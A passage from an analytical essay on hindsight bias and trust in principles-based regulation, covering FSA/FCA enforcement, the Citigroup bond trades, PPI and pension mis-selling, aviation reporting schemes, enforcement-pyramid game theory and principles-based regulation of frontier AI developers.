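Hindsight also gives a firm a reason to keep quiet about risks. A memo that puts the chance of harm at 5 per cent and recommends going ahead is a sign of good management, because it shows that the firm looked for the danger and weighed it. If the harm occurs, the same memo becomes evidence that the firm knew of the danger. In the drawbridge experiment, one exhibit was a memo from the city's disaster commission that listed flooding, car accidents and boat collisions among the bridge's hazards and recommended that the city consider a winter operator. The bakery's lawyer could use it against the city, which would have been less prepared without the commission but also harder to sue.

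A firm that draws this lesson may discuss risks by telephone, ask lawyers to supervise its reviews so that the results stay confidential, or avoid asking a question whose answer it would have to record. It may also delay telling its supervisor about a near miss until it is sure it has to. It is hard to know how often this happens, because nobody can easily count memos that were never written. But it clearly makes firms harder to supervise. Openness was a useful sign of quality in the Australian nursing homes, but it would stop being one if honest firms learned that regulators would use it to condemn them, because those firms would start to look like the ones with something to hide.

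A written record can also protect a firm, because it is often the best evidence of what the managers knew and why they decided as they did. Whether it helps or hurts the firm depends largely on how the regulator reads it. If the regulator asks whether the 5 per cent estimate was sensible, firms have a reason to write such estimates down, but if it treats every recorded doubt as an admission of fault, they have a reason to stop. AI developers face the same choice when they decide how frankly to describe an unlikely danger in a risk assessment before releasing a model.

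### When hindsight is only an excuse

Firms also complain of hindsight when they have behaved badly. The main British example is the mis-selling of personal pensions. The Securities and Investments Board, the FSA's predecessor, ordered firms to review past sales, relying on broad duties to know the customer and to recommend only suitable products. Critics accused it of applying those duties retrospectively, because firms had sold pensions this way for years without regulators acting against them.

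The complaint is partly fair, because a regulator's long silence can lead an honest firm to think its practice is acceptable. But it concerns how the regulator interpreted the duty, and does not show that the harm was unforeseeable. An adviser who persuaded someone to leave a good workplace pension could have compared it with the new one on the day of the sale. If the new pension looked worse that day, the advice was bad even if stock market gains later made up the difference. Pointing to the rest of the industry is a weak defence, because a whole industry can neglect the same obvious check.

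The most useful test is therefore whether the regulator would condemn the same decision if it had ended well. Most students who did not know about the flood accepted the city's choice, so a finding against the city seems to depend on the flood, whereas one against the pension adviser does not depend on later events. The test also has to cover facts that the firm could easily have discovered, or firms would benefit from not looking for them. It is close to the FSA's predictability test, which was whether a firm could reasonably have predicted at the time that its conduct would breach a Principle.

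Citigroup's "Dr Evil" bond trades are a mixed case. The bank did face interpretive risk, since by Black's account nobody in the market had imagined such a strategy. But the traders' program sent orders for more bonds than existed, and the bank could have foreseen that this might disrupt the market. Even without the disruption, the FSA could have asked why the bank's risk controls had let the program run.

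A bad outcome may also legitimately make a regulator more suspicious, because, as Fischhoff points out, people can learn from how events turn out. Suppose half the firms in an industry are careful and have a 1 per cent chance of causing harm, and the other half are careless and have a 10 per cent chance. If a supervisor cannot tell them apart and one causes harm, the chance that it was careless is 0.10/(0.10 + 0.01), or about 91 per cent. That justifies an investigation, because the harm is evidence about conduct the supervisor has not yet seen. But if the investigation then shows exactly what the firm knew and did, the harm adds very little, and a supervisor who still counts it against the firm is judging by hindsight. The FSA's duty to show that a firm was at fault does not remove this danger, because fault usually depends on what the firm should have foreseen.

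Telling investigators to be fair is unlikely to be enough, as the drawbridge jurors showed. According to Palo Alto University's summary, the best method is to make people consider how the same facts could have led to a different result. Kamin and Rachlinski suspect their own version failed because it only asked jurors to imagine a different result, while the successful studies made participants state their reasons. A regulator could therefore require investigators to write down, before reaching a view, why the firm's decision might have turned out well. Another method is to give an outside expert only the documents the firm had when it decided, without revealing the outcome. Oeberst and Goeckenjan suggest this for medical cases but concede that it cannot work when the case is famous. The collapse of a large bank would be too well known for this method.

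## How regulators promise not to judge by hindsight, and whether they keep to it

A firm has to decide how to act long before any investigation begins, so fair methods of investigation reassure it only if it can count on them in advance. Regulators have tried to give that assurance through policy statements, burdens of proof, approved guidance and legal protections, some of which bind the regulator much more tightly than others.

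### Predictability and fault

The FSA's best-known assurance was its predictability test, under which it would punish only breaches that a firm could have predicted when it acted. When firms said they feared enforcement by hindsight, the FSA replied that it did "not believe such concerns are justified", according to Insurance Regulation & Accounting's *FSA explains principles-based regulation*. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which took over this part of the FSA's work in 2013, has kept the test. The FCA also promises not to apply later, higher standards to earlier conduct in *ENFG 3 Other matters relevant to enforcement investigations* (2025), part of its enforcement guide.

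How much the test protects firms depends on what they must be able to predict. John Tiner, then the FSA's chief executive, explained in 2006 that a breach could be predictable even if the firm had not known it was in breach, as long as it would have "realised the risks" if it had thought about the question. But a firm reading a broad duty can nearly always see some risk that the regulator will disagree with its reading, so by this standard almost any such disagreement was predictable. Black and colleagues doubted that the test would make firms confident enough to try different ways of complying. They suggested that the FSA accept any interpretation within a reasonable range, or give a "due diligence" defence to firms that took all reasonable steps to interpret and apply a Principle in good faith.

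They also distinguished certainty, where everyone agrees what a rule means, from predictability, where a firm knows how the regulator will respond. A firm can accept an uncertain duty if it knows the regulator will respond to an honest mistake with a conversation rather than a fine.

The test is also a statement of policy, which the regulator can rewrite. In an earlier version of its guide, the FCA warned that it would be wrong to think of the test as a legal one for deciding whether a firm had broken the rules. The new guide, which Pygott's *The new FCA Enforcement Guide* dates to June 2025, omits that warning but is still only guidance. The people who apply the test also already know what happened after the firm acted. A lawyer from outside the investigation team reviews each case before it goes to the committee that decides contested cases. This review is a useful check on an overeager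 investigator but probably a weak one on hindsight, because the lawyer also knows what happened.

The regulator's duty to show fault protects a firm that understood the Principle but failed to meet it for reasons beyond its control. Black and colleagues point out that this duty is hard to reconcile with regulation by outcomes. If the regulator has to prove fault, it, and ultimately a tribunal, decides which steps were reasonable, and the firm loses some of the freedom that regulation by outcomes was supposed to give it. Without a fault requirement, though, a firm could break the rules merely by missing a vaguely defined outcome, and Black and colleagues expected that to produce stifling over-compliance.

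Accountancy Age's *FCA say firms act without “foresight”* reports that Mark Steward, the FCA's director of enforcement, defended its record in 2020. He said that in every case from the previous year there was "no evidence" that the firm or its senior managers had used the Principles when making the decisions that led to the breach. If so, the FCA was choosing its cases roughly as it had promised, since a firm that never considered its duty can hardly complain that the regulator rejected its interpretation. But Steward was describing his own department's cases, and a firm that had considered the duty without writing anything down might look the same. Lawyers at the event still thought the Principles were unclear, and one of them, Sumitra Subramanian, said they gave the FCA "maximum flexibility" to say afterwards what a firm should have done.

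### Guidance as a shield, and safe harbours

Firms were supposed to be able to defend themselves with the trade association guidance that the FSA confirmed, and the FSA was not supposed to use it against them. Compliance Monitor's *Industry guidance to receive FSA seal of approval* lists three versions that the FSA considered. A "safe harbour" would have required a change to the Handbook after consultation. A "sturdy breakwater" would have bound only the FSA, and "implicit recognition" would have bound nobody. The FSA generally preferred the breakwater, which is quicker to set up than a safe harbour but does not stop a customer from taking a complaint elsewhere.

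Guidance written to reassure firms can now also help to prove a case against them. The FCA says that its guidance is not binding and that a firm can comply with the rules without following it. But it may use guidance to show that a firm could have predicted a breach, or to answer a firm's defence that the regulator is applying retrospective standards. It may use industry guidance in similar ways. This is fair up to a point, because published guidance is evidence of what a firm could have known.

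Black and colleagues describe two cases in which the FSA held firms to standards that did not formally bind them. In 2007 it penalised Nationwide, a building society, partly for not following a report on information security that the FSA had never issued as formal guidance. It also fined Deutsche Bank for breaching price stabilisation rules that did not apply to the bank, because the bank had committed to follow them in its internal policy. A firm could reasonably conclude from the second case that it is safer not to commit itself in writing to more than the law requires.

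A safe harbour is a rule that treats a firm as having complied if it does a stated thing. Under one in the FSA's insurance rules, a firm that needed to collect information complied if it could show that it was reasonable to rely on what another person had told it in writing. International bank capital rules similarly let a bank either calculate its capital by bright-line rules or take on the work of building its own risk model. This choice suits small firms in particular.

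Safe harbours are slow to write and can go out of date, and like other detailed rules they encourage creative compliance. Firms also tend to choose them over other ways of complying, which reduces the variety that principles were meant to allow. And a firm protected by a safe harbour from one rule may still face action under the broader Principle above it.

### Protecting people who report their own errors

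Aviation regulators face a version of the problem in which unreported mistakes can lead to deaths. A pilot who misheard an altitude and corrected the mistake may not report it if doing so could end their career. Under the US Aviation Safety Action Program, airline employees report such events to a committee with one member each from the airline, the Federal Aviation Administration and usually the employees' union. If the committee accepts a report, the regulator generally responds with retraining or a warning letter instead of a fine or a suspended licence. The programme excludes crimes, drug and alcohol use, deliberate falsification and intentional disregard for safety.

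The European Union's Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015, puts the protection into law. It requires aviation staff to report serious occurrences within 72 hours. In return, governments must not bring proceedings over unintentional breaches they learned of only through a report, although national criminal law still applies. Employers may not punish the reporter either. The protection does not cover wilful misconduct or a manifest and serious disregard of an obvious risk.

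The clearest evidence that such protection changes behaviour comes from Denmark, which introduced a similar law in 2001. Danish air traffic controllers filed about 15 reports in the year before the law and more than 900 in the year after. They reported hundreds of events that they would presumably have kept to themselves before, though the increase does not prove that flying became safer.

The American programme depends more on goodwill. Pilots at several airlines, including American Airlines, lost access to the programme for a time in the late 2000s, when companies and unions were in dispute over discipline. In 2009 the US Transportation Department's inspector general found that weak guidance had allowed inconsistent use and possible abuse of the programme, and that the regulator was getting too little of the data.

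Financial regulators could copy only part of this. A pilot is on board the aircraft and gains nothing from the error, while a bank that sells an unsuitable product keeps the commission. If reporting the sale gave the bank immunity, it could sell the product knowing it could report it later, so a scheme for firms would at least have to make them repay their customers. The aviation rules rightly protect the report while leaving the regulator free to act on evidence from elsewhere.

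### Personal pensions

In 1988 the British government began allowing employees to leave their employers' pension schemes and buy personal pensions instead. Many did so on the advice of salespeople and were often left worse off. In 1994 the Securities and Investments Board began reviewing these sales, and firms attacked the review as retrospective. An association of independent advisers took the board to court in 1995 over its guidance on the review. Black and colleagues cite the case to support the idea that a regulator may not make new rules outside its statutory procedure. The review still went ahead, and more than a million people eventually received over £11 billion in total.

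The review judged each sale by the standards in force when it took place, so formally the regulators did not apply new ones. Hindsight mainly affected the compensation, which depended on what the customer had lost by the time of the review. That is unavoidable when compensating for a loss. The FCA's present guide states that consequences may follow even if the conduct was "widespread within the industry", which answers the complaint that regulators had long tolerated such sales.

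### The Citigroup bond trades

Citigroup's traders sold most of their bonds through MTS, an electronic platform whose rules obliged banks to keep offering prices. According to the FSA's *Final Notice* (2005), they sent 188 orders in 18 seconds in August 2004. They meant to sell €8 billion to €9 billion of bonds and assumed that 20 to 30 per cent of the orders would fail, but none failed in the way they expected. When confirmations were slow to appear, they ran part of the program again, which brought the total to €12.9 billion. Within ten minutes, other banks' offers to buy the affected bonds fell from about €12.4 billion to €195 million.

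Citigroup maintained that it had broken no rules. GlobalCapital's *FSA sends confusing signal with £14m Citigroup fine* reports that William Mills, who ran the bank's European corporate and investment bank, called the affair "an issue of control". The FSA did not accuse Citigroup of market manipulation and found it careless but not reckless. It based the £4 million fine and the order to give up £9.96 million in profit on the two Principles alone.

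The FSA kept its promise when it judged the bank's controls. Nobody in compliance, legal or independent risk management had reviewed the plan, the managers had not agreed how large the trade could be, and the testing could not have shown what so many simultaneous orders would do. A regulator could have criticised all this before the first bond was sold. One trader had also emailed a list of possible side effects two weeks earlier, including driving smaller dealers out of the market. Some of the traders and their managers never saw the email, but it shows that someone at the bank could foresee harm to the market.

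Black and colleagues object that the FSA's finding on market disruption turned a duty of care into a duty not to disrupt the orderly operation of markets, a duty that might not have survived consultation if the FSA had proposed it as a rule. GlobalCapital asked whether the trade would have been acceptable if senior managers had considered it properly, but an FSA spokesperson only repeated that the bank had been careless. Varma complained in *FSA Fine on Citigroup is total nonsense* that the FSA had found a way to punish Citigroup without proving a serious charge. A firm planning an aggressive but well-supervised trade could not have learned from the decision whether the trade was allowed.

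The claim that no other rule was broken is also only partly true. In October 2005 the platform's appeals board found that Citigroup had breached three of the platform's own regulations and suspended it for a month, according to Mondo Visione's *MTS Wise Men Committee (Appeals Board, Collegio Di Probiviri)* (2005). One prohibited acts that could harm the smooth operation of the market. That was itself a broad standard, but the bank had agreed to it and had never trained its traders in it. The platform set a precise limit on rapid selling only afterwards, capping sales at €1 billion in two minutes or a fifth of the recent average, whichever was greater.

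### Payment protection insurance

Payment protection insurance covers loan repayments if the borrower falls ill or loses a job. British banks sold it widely, and in the year to March 2009 the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles customers' disputes with financial firms, upheld 89 per cent of complaints about it. In August 2010 the FSA told firms how to assess complaints about past sales. It listed common failings and linked them to the Principles as well as to detailed rules. If a sale was substantially flawed, firms were to presume that the customer would not otherwise have bought the policy, unless the evidence suggested they would have.

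The British Bankers' Association challenged this in court (*British Bankers Association v The Financial Services Authority*, Ouseley 2011). The banks argued that customers could not sue over a breach of a Principle, so a breach could not entitle them to compensation by another route. They also argued that where the FSA had written detailed rules on selling insurance, a firm that followed those rules had done all it had to do. Finally, they said the FSA had bypassed a statutory procedure for industry-wide compensation, which had safeguards for firms.

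One dispute was over refunds. Many customers paid for the whole policy at the start, and if they repaid the loan early they got back less than the unused share of the premium. The banks said the detailed rules required a written summary of the policy and a spoken reminder to read it, and that they had designed their training around the rules as written. The FSA now listed it as a failing if a salesperson did not make the refund terms clear before the sale, which might mean explaining them aloud if the sale was face to face. The banks also pointed to a 2006 decision in which the ombudsman had rejected a complaint because the refund terms were in the documents, and to three later decisions against firms whose documents seemed to comply.

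The FSA replied that it had always told firms in its Handbook that the detailed rules did not cover everything the Principles required. One of its officials said the banks' argument might allow a firm, for example, to sell a policy to someone who could never claim on it, or to sell without advice a policy that cost more than it could ever pay out, because no detailed rule specifically prohibited either.

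Ouseley accepted that the FSA's position on refunds went further than the detailed rules but held that this was lawful. He wrote that the Principles were the "ever present substrata" to which the FSA added specific rules. He dismissed the challenge on every ground, and the banks did not appeal. Fountain Court Chambers' *FSA wins landmark judicial review on PPI mis-selling* (2011) put the expected cost to the industry at £1.1 billion to £3.2 billion, but the banks eventually paid more than £38 billion.

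Industry lawyers saw this as court-approved hindsight. Brown, in *Precedent set for how ‘priciples-based’ regulation*, goes too far in describing the FSA as having applied the Principles retrospectively, because they had covered these sales since 2005 and the Handbook said so. But a bank that knew the Principles applied did not necessarily know that they required a spoken explanation of refunds. Ouseley did not have to decide whether it could have known, because the banks argued about the meaning of the statute and did not claim that the FSA had broken a promise to them. The judgment therefore leaves the predictability test largely untested.

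It also confirmed that the ombudsman works under a different standard. By law, the ombudsman must decide what is "fair and reasonable in all the circumstances". Ouseley held that this allows an award against a firm that has followed every specific rule, as long as the ombudsman explains why. He thought it very likely that the ombudsman's approach had not changed. But he found that the decisions he saw did not make clear whether the firms had complied with the detailed rules. His provisional view was that if the firms had complied, the ombudsman's reasons were inadequate.

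Firms continued to complain that the ombudsman judged old conduct by new standards, and the Treasury addressed this in a review published in July 2025. It proposed to keep the "fair and reasonable" test but to require the ombudsman to find that a firm had acted fairly if it had followed the relevant FCA rules. The ombudsman would have to ask the FCA what an unclear rule meant, and customers would normally have ten years to complain. The main changes needed legislation. They would stop the ombudsman from setting a higher standard than the regulator, but the FCA's Principles are also rules, so a firm that had followed only the detailed rules might still lose.

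### Why firms doubt the promise, and why it has limits

A regulator has good reason to promise firms that it won't judge them by hindsight while they are deciding what to do, but much less reason to keep that promise after people have lost money. Black and colleagues worried that regulators would interpret the Principles after the event, sometimes in a "politically charged environment". Citigroup faced such an environment, because many of the governments whose bonds it sold were outraged.

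Officials also change, and a bank that sold a ten-year product in 1999 would have dealt with three of them before the product matured. The FSA's early assurance about cases based on the Principles alone came from its chairman, Howard Davies, in a 1999 letter to London's investment banks. In practice the FSA brought such cases often, and it fined Citigroup a year before Tiner withdrew the assurance. After the financial crisis Tiner's successor, Hector Sants, called it "illusory" to think that the FSA could operate on principles alone, according to Professional Adviser's *FSA admits weakness of 'principles-based' regulation*.

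A promise can still be useful if firms only half believe it. Suppose again that a practice is worth 10 to a firm, has a 5 per cent chance of ending badly, and brings a penalty of 400 if the regulator then finds a breach. A regulator who keeps the promise finds a breach in 20 per cent of bad endings, and one who judges by hindsight does so in 60 per cent. If q is the chance that the regulator keeps the promise, the expected penalty is

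0.05 × 400 × (0.2q + 0.6(1 − q)) = 12 − 8q.

The firm goes ahead if the expected penalty is below 10, so q only has to exceed 0.25. If the chance of a bad outcome is 10 per cent, the expected penalty doubles to 24 − 16q and q has to exceed 0.875. Firms will therefore go ahead with fairly safe business even if they doubt the promise, but will adopt riskier practices only if they believe it almost completely.

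Regulators could make the promise more believable by writing it into law, as the European aviation rules do, or by letting an independent tribunal enforce it. Black saw early signs that the tribunal hearing appeals from the FSA would require the FSA to be quite precise about what firms had to do. But a binding promise also protects firms that do not deserve it. If the banks had won in 2011, a seller could have defended selling a worthless policy by pointing out that no detailed rule mentioned it. The FSA cited an earlier case about a solicitor, in which the judges rejected a similar argument because it would let professionals behave deplorably in any way the rule-makers had failed to foresee.

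The due diligence defence that Black and colleagues proposed seems a better compromise than a safe harbour for every firm that followed the detailed rules. It would have helped a bank that had considered how to explain refunds and reached a defensible answer, but not one that sold insurance to people who could never claim. However, a dishonest firm could prepare a file in advance to make its decision look carefully considered, so the regulator would still have to check whether the firm believed its own reasons.

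## The trust paradox: principles need the trust they are meant to create

A due diligence defence helps an honest firm only if the regulator believes the firm's account of its reasons, and the firm will give a frank account only if it expects a fair hearing. Black sees the same difficulty in principles-based regulation as a whole. She argues that principles work only if each side trusts the other to do its part. The regulator has to state its goals clearly and apply the principles predictably, and the firm has to work out honestly how to meet them. Repeated dealings under principles can build this trust, but the regime cannot begin to work until the trust exists.

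Black's claim that principles require a high level of trust to "operate at all" seems too strong, because the FSA could fine Citigroup under two Principles whether or not it trusted the bank. But the regime still needs trust in areas enforcement can't reach, such as a bank's own thinking about what fairness requires, and most of what supporters of principles hoped to gain lies in those areas.

Repeated dealings plausibly build trust. When a firm reports its own mistakes, the supervisor gets some evidence of its honesty. If the supervisor responds to an honest mistake with a phone call instead of a fine, the firm learns how the supervisor treats such mistakes. Black presents this as a possibility and does not show how often it happens.

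Her argument would be a true paradox only if principles were the only source of the trust they need, and she does not claim that. Trust can also come from years of fair dealing under detailed rules, or from a tribunal with a good record. British Columbia's example suggests that a regulator can build a working relationship first and add principles later. Trust can also grow gradually. The difficulty is therefore in getting started, and a regulator and an industry may never overcome it.

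### A game with two stable outcomes

A simple game with invented payoffs shows how two well-meaning parties can get stuck. The regulator can trust the firm, leaving it room to interpret a principle and discussing honest mistakes, or it can be defensive, demanding proof of everything and punishing every error. The firm can trust the regulator and be open about its doubts, or it can be defensive, hiding them and doing the minimum it can justify.

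| | Firm trusts | Firm is defensive |
|---|---|---|
| **Regulator trusts** | 4 each | Regulator 0, firm 3 |
| **Regulator is defensive** | Regulator 3, firm 0 | 2 each |

Each side does best by matching the other. If the other side trusts, a side gets 4 by trusting and 3 by being defensive. If the other side is defensive, it gets 0 by trusting and 2 by being defensive. Mutual trust and mutual defensiveness are therefore both stable, since neither side gains by changing its behaviour alone, even though both would prefer mutual trust.

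Each side has to choose without knowing what the other will do. If r is the probability that the other side will trust, trusting has an expected payoff of 4r, and being defensive has one of 3r + 2(1 − r), or 2 + r. Trusting pays when

4r > 2 + r, or r > 2/3.

The supervisor's earlier threshold for trusting a firm concerned the firm's reliability. Here, the firm's conduct depends partly on what it expects from the supervisor, so beliefs can be self-fulfilling.

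Suppose each side estimates r from ten past dealings, and the other side trusted in six of them. Both put r at 60 per cent, so both are defensive. Each then sees the other being defensive and lowers its estimate, to 55 per cent after one more dealing and 40 per cent after five. If the other side had trusted in seven of the ten, both would have trusted, and each estimate would have risen from 70 to 80 per cent after five more dealings. The payoffs are the same in both cases, and nobody is dishonest in either.

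Experience does not correct a low estimate of the other party's trustworthiness, because a defensive party never finds out how the other would have responded to trust. A supervisor who demands every file will mostly deal with the firm's lawyers, and may reasonably conclude that the firm has something to hide.

Many firms have worse incentives than this game assumes. Scholz (1984), in *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement*, based a similar model partly on two Californian air pollution cases. If the firm and the agency cooperate, the firm spends $2 million a year and cuts emissions by 100 tons. If neither cooperates, it spends $3 million and cuts 75 tons. But if the firm misleads a cooperative agency, it spends only $1 million, and if the agency is strict with a cooperative firm, the firm spends $4 million and cuts 125 tons. Each side therefore does better by being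 defensive whatever the other does, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. In a single encounter, neither side gains by trusting the other, even if it is certain the other will cooperate.

Repeated encounters can change that if each side cooperates until the other cheats, retaliates, and then forgives. This strategy is called tit-for-tat. The American legal scholar Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, one of the nursing home researchers, restate the conditions for it to work in *Tripartism* (1991), following the political scientist Robert Axelrod. Let w be the weight a player gives to the next encounter relative to this one, which depends partly on how likely they are to meet again. If T is the payoff from cheating a cooperator, R from mutual cooperation, P from mutual conflict and S from being cheated, cooperation can last only if

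w > (T − R)/(T − P) and w > (T − R)/(R − S).

With Scholz's figures, both fractions equal 1/2 for the firm and the agency. A bank that meets its supervisor every month would easily pass, but a small broker who deals with the FSA's call centre every few years might not.

A Montana road law illustrates what can happen without a continuing relationship. For several years the state required only that drivers keep to a "reasonable and prudent" speed. It repealed the standard in 1999, after its supreme court held the wording unconstitutionally vague. Ford (2010), in *Principles-Based Securities Regulation in the Wake of the Global Financial Crisis*, warns against reading much into this example, because financial regulation is more complex and its officials are more expert. But a driver and a patrol officer also have little chance to develop a shared idea of what is reasonable.

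Repetition makes trust possible but does not guarantee it. *Tripartism* acknowledges that many worse outcomes are also stable in repeated play. For example, two players who both follow tit-for-tat but start out defensive will retaliate against each other forever unless one of them trusts first.

### Too little enforcement and too much

Firms judge what a regulator will do largely from what it punishes. Black's enforcement paradox is that principles need enforcement to be credible, but too much enforcement turns principles into detailed rules. In the game above, weak enforcement raises what a firm gains by taking advantage of a trusting regulator, perhaps from 3 to more than 4. Heavy enforcement makes the firm think the regulator is less likely to treat it fairly.

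If a regulator fails to punish the worst firms, most of the others may stop complying too. Scholz cites a rough estimate by Chester Bowles, who worked at the American agency that controlled prices in the Second World War. Bowles thought that about 20 per cent of firms would obey any rule, 5 per cent would always disobey, and the other 75 per cent would obey if they believed the agency would punish the 5 per cent.

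A regulator could try to punish dishonest readings of a principle and forgive honest ones, but politics makes this hard to sustain. Black draws on Christine Parker's idea of a "compliance trap", in which firms contest tough enforcement and the regulator, lacking political support for treating its law as morally serious, softens its approach to avoid the conflict. Principles are especially vulnerable to this because firms can dispute their meaning. After a well-publicised disaster the pressure reverses, and Scholz expects agencies to crack down on all firms, including those that have cooperated. An industry may therefore see too little enforcement for years and then too much.

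### The enforcement pyramid

The best-known answer to this problem is the enforcement pyramid, which Ayres and Braithwaite, in *Responsive Regulation*, made the centre of a strategy combining persuasion with sanctions. An earlier version, from Braithwaite, in *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, has these steps:

1. The regulator tries to persuade the firm.
2. It sends a warning letter.
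3. It imposes a civil fine.
4. It brings a criminal prosecution.
5. It closes the plant or suspends the firm's licence.
6. It revokes the licence.

The regulator moves up a step only when the previous one fails, and returns to cooperation when the firm reforms. Most cases should end at the lowest step because firms can see that harsher sanctions may follow. Braithwaite argues that several sanctions work better than one drastic one. If a regulator's only power is to take a television station off the air, it can hardly ever use that power, so stations have little reason to take the threat seriously.

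The pyramid helps trust get started because the regulator trusts first. Suppose the regulator expects six dealings with a firm that is currently defensive. With the payoffs in the table, it loses 2 by trusting the firm in the first dealing. If the firm responds by trusting in the other five, the regulator gains 2 each time, or 10 in total. If the firm does not respond, the regulator becomes defensive again and has lost only 2. Trusting first is therefore worthwhile if the chance of a response is above 20 per cent, far below the two thirds needed in a single encounter. This weakens Black's claim that a high level of trust must come first, at least for firms that a regulator meets often. The pyramid doesn't help where one failure could be catastrophic. If the payoff from trusting a defensive firm were −100 instead of 0, the regulator would lose 102 in the first dealing, and five good dealings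 could not make up for it.

Principles also make it harder to know when to escalate. Tit-for-tat assumes that each player can tell when the other has cheated, but an honest misreading of a principle can look like cheating. If a regulator mistakes honest conduct for cheating 10 per cent of the time, an honest firm has a 35 per cent chance of getting through ten dealings without an undeserved response. The pyramid limits the damage, since the response would usually be a conversation or a letter. A regulator that went straight to a large fine would lose the firm's trust much faster.

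*Consequences of Tit-for-Tat Enforcement* calls this arguably the most influential recent model of regulatory enforcement, but there is better evidence of its influence than of its effects. Braithwaite describes a study of 96 Australian regulators that found a group, which he calls "Benign Big Guns", with enormous powers they almost never used. The central bank could take over other banks, for example, and the broadcasting tribunal could revoke licences. He suggests that great power in reserve makes persuasion work, but says the data could not show which agencies were more effective. The broadcasting tribunal also fits his explanation poorly, because he had just described closing a television station as a threat too drastic to be credible. From outside, it can be hard to tell whether an agency that never uses its powers is very persuasive or quite helpless. Braithwaite (2005), in *Responsive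 Regulation and Developing Economies*, points out that such powers also cost money and require a capable state.

### Freedom in stages and outside checks

A regulator can also start with small freedoms and extend them as a firm earns them. Suppose a supervisor puts the chance that a firm will trust at 60 per cent. At full stakes, the expected payoff is 2.4 from trusting and 2.6 from being defensive, so the supervisor should be defensive. Trusting the firm in a trial with a tenth of the stakes lowers the expected payoff by only 0.02. If the trial reliably shows how the firm will behave, the supervisor can then trust if the firm will and be defensive if it won't, which raises the expected payoff at full stakes from 2.6 to 3.2.

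The trial is weak evidence of honesty because a dishonest firm has good reason to behave well during it. Braithwaite (2002), in *Rewards and Regulation*, argues that rewards are less useful in regulation than in markets because firms are more likely to game them. The supervisor learns more if the firm has a chance to cheat when it thinks nobody is watching. A trial is also a better test of competence than of honesty, since a firm can't easily fake skill.

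Braithwaite's second pyramid, for whole industries, runs in the opposite direction. It begins with self-regulation, and if the industry abuses that freedom, the state takes it away in steps, ending with detailed commands and automatic punishment. This approach is quicker to start but puts more at risk in the meantime.

Outside verification changes the payoffs. Suppose auditors catch enough defensive conduct that a regulator who trusts a defensive firm gets 1 instead of 0, while the firm gets 2 instead of 3. The threshold for trusting then falls from two thirds to one half for both sides. Auditors do not protect the firm from an unfair regulator, though. If a tribunal also raised a trusting firm's payoff against a defensive regulator from 0 to 1, the firm's threshold would fall to one third. Trust on both sides therefore probably requires checks on both the firm and the regulator.

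### Starting with principles and adding rules

In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) apply a version of this thinking to frontier AI. They recommend that governments begin with broad duties, such as keeping risks to an acceptable level, and add detailed rules as knowledge grows. Some requirements, such as what developers must report about their models, could be specific from the start. Others, such as preventing misuse, should stay abstract because the best techniques keep changing.

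Proposals for principles-based regulation of frontier AI include ways to check developers' claims, so the regulator does not have to take them at their word. Before deployment, developers might have to submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough. Some regulators might work permanently in developers' offices, and outside auditors would check claims such as whether a company had followed its own safety policy. Meanwhile, governments would urgently build up their expertise.

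The proposal by Schuett and colleagues rests on seven assumptions. They assume that the risks are poorly understood, that safety practices are immature, and that developers are best placed to improve those practices. They also assume that developers' incentives differ from the public interest, that regulators lack expertise and information, and that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. Finally, they assume that developers are rich enough to cope with uncertainty.

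The assumption about judging practices matters most. A safety case may leave out a danger that neither side has considered, and a regulator who could not have written the case may not notice, even though checking an answer is often easier than finding one. Wealth helps a company survive an unfair penalty but gives it no reason to expect fair treatment.

American nuclear regulation moved in the opposite direction, from specific rules towards principles, beginning in the 1990s, after the rules had failed to prevent the Three Mile Island accident and had come to seem too burdensome. Schuett and colleagues point out that nuclear regulators initially knew more than the industry, because the military had developed the technology, whereas AI companies know more than their regulators. That is a good reason to begin AI regulation with principles, since a regulator can't write good rules about something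 it doesn't understand. But it also means the regulator would depend most on developers when it was least able to check them. The close oversight in the proposal makes this reliance tolerable, so a government that adopted the principles but postponed the oversight would take a much larger risk than Schuett and colleagues recommend.

### The case for rules, and for distrust

Black argues that detailed rules do not avoid most of these difficulties. Critics have accused Canadian securities regulators of lax enforcement under detailed rules. Companies with detailed rules also have weak compliance departments and calculate whether a breach would be profitable. She is persuasive on these points but less so on trust itself, because an inspector can measure a fire door without trusting its owner. Detailed rules make mutual defensiveness more bearable. If they raised its payoff from 2 to 3, the regulator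 and firm would need less from each other, but the threshold for moving to trust would rise from two thirds to three quarters. A country with a workable rulebook therefore has less to gain from principles and would find them harder to adopt.

Ford defends principles-based regulation, but argues that the 2008 crisis showed the danger of a hands-off attitude, under which principles can slide into self-regulation. For example, regulators let banks set their capital reserves using their own risk models, with very little scrutiny. She wants regulators with enough staff, information and expertise to challenge the industry, and enough independence to avoid thinking like it. She would also consider bright-line rules for matters such as capital.

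One weakness of her defence is that supporters could blame any failure of principles on a regulator that was not sceptical enough. She does note that the United States, with its more rules-based system, fared no better than Britain, though the two countries differed in many other ways. Still, her proposal makes the starting problem easier, because a government cannot make the two sides trust each other but can hire examiners and demand information without waiting for firms to become trustworthy.

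Another objection is that close relations between regulators and firms lead to capture, so regulation should be based on distrust. *Tripartism* accepts much of this. The conditions that encourage cooperation, such as repeated contact and discretion, also encourage capture and corruption. The usual safeguards, such as rotating officials and limiting their discretion, make cooperation harder.

Distrust is a reasonable basis for regulation where one mistake could be disastrous, or where the regulator rarely meets the firm. Elsewhere it does a lot of harm. Braithwaite warns that a very punitive mining inspectorate will spend more time in court than in mines, and that firms will teach one another how to resist it. Friendliness is a poor test of capture. Tit-for-tat works only if the regulator will retaliate when a firm cheats, and in *Tripartism*'s model, capture weakens the regulator's incentive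 to do so. A regulator can cooperate with a bank and be friendly to it without being captured, as long as it would still fine the bank for lying.

Ayres and Braithwaite's remedy is to give public interest groups a place in the process, so that someone else can notice when a regulator stops retaliating. They describe their case as purely theoretical, but an Australian consumer federation gives some idea of how it might work. The federation could sit on only about 50 product standards committees at a time. It sometimes declined a seat but asked for the drafts and minutes. It trusted the standards body to warn it of important issues, because the body knew the federation would probably find out anyway and cause political trouble. But a consumer group can read a draft product standard much more easily than it can judge a bank's risk model.

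## How lapses destroy trust and how it is rebuilt

A regulator and a firm can spend years building trust and lose most of it through one lapse, a failure by either to do what the other was relying on it to do. A careful supervisor will often lose trust this quickly because a serious failure is much better evidence about a firm than an uneventful year.

### Why one failure outweighs several good years

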